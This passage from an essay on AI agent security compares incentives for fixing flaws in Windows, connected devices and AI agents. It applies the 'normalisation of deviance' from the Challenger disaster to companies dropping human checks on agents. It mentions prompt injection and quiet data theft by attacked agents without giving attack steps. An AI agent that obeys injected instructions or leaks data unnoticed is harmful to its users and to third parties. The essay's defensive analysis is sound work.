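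The Act defines a vulnerability broadly enough to include prompt injection, which every maker of agents knows about. A literal reading of the ban on known exploitable flaws might therefore keep nearly all agents off the market. Regulators will more likely ask whether the maker sensibly limited the damage, since the duty to avoid such flaws depends on an assessment of the product's risks.

### When nothing goes wrong

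Even companies that would bear the losses themselves may come to underestimate them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986 because a seal in one of its rockets failed. Engineers had seen damaged seals after earlier flights. Each time the shuttle returned safely, people at NASA found it easier to treat the damage as acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

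Johann Rehberger, who published the August 2025 series on flaws in coding agents, applied the idea to AI that December in Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He argues that companies let unreliable models take important actions, find that this usually goes well, and then drop human checks because "it worked last time". Willison (2025) similarly worried that nobody would care about prompt injection until it caused serious, well-publicised economic harm. He has since predicted an AI version of the Challenger disaster, according to Lenny's Newsletter.

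A record without incidents is even weaker evidence of safety for an agent than it was for the shuttle. Every launch strained the shuttle's seals, so a safe return showed at least that they had held. An agent that has handled 10,000 ordinary emails may never have been attacked, and if so, its record is no evidence of how well it would resist an attack.

However, people can accept a known risk for good reasons. A company might estimate what an attack would cost, restrict what the agent can access, and decide that the time saved is worth the remaining risk. "Deviance" also implies an accepted standard, and the industry has hardly settled on one for agents.

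This objection is convincing when the company has tested the agent, would notice an attack and would bear the loss itself. It is much weaker when customers or strangers would bear the loss, because a choice that is rational for the company can still be bad for them. For example, OpenAI switched off memory when it launched ChatGPT Agent. Restoring it because new tests had gone well would be a reasoned choice, but restoring it only because nobody had reported a theft would be the habit Rehberger describes.

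### Which conditions hold for agents

Windows improved faster than connected devices did, although Microsoft had the harder technical problem. The differences lay mostly in who suffered from an attack and who was able to respond:

| Condition | Windows | Connected devices | AI agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who suffers | Mostly customers | Mostly third parties | Often the user, sometimes others |
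| Whether victims notice | Usually | Rarely | Often not, if data is stolen quietly |
| Who can deliver a fix | Microsoft | Many makers, often with no easy way | The maker for hosted agents; otherwise each user must update |
| Known fix | For many memory errors | Yes | For ordinary flaws, but not for prompt injection |

Hosted agents from large companies most resemble Windows after 2002. OpenAI could give every Atlas user a more resistant model at once, which is faster than Microsoft could update Windows in 2004. These companies also have competitors, so a customer who loses trust in one can leave.

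Langflow servers and abandoned MCP servers look more like the connected cameras of 2016. Most of their flaws can be fixed in known ways, but users don't install the patches or no one is left to write them. The device case suggests that people who could apply a simple fix may not do so for years if they lose little by waiting.

Code Red and Blaster were impossible to ignore, and angry customers pushed Microsoft to make Windows more secure. Hosted agents lack this pressure because attacks on them can easily go unnoticed. The EU's reporting duty could reveal some of these attacks, but manufacturers have to report only exploitation they know about.
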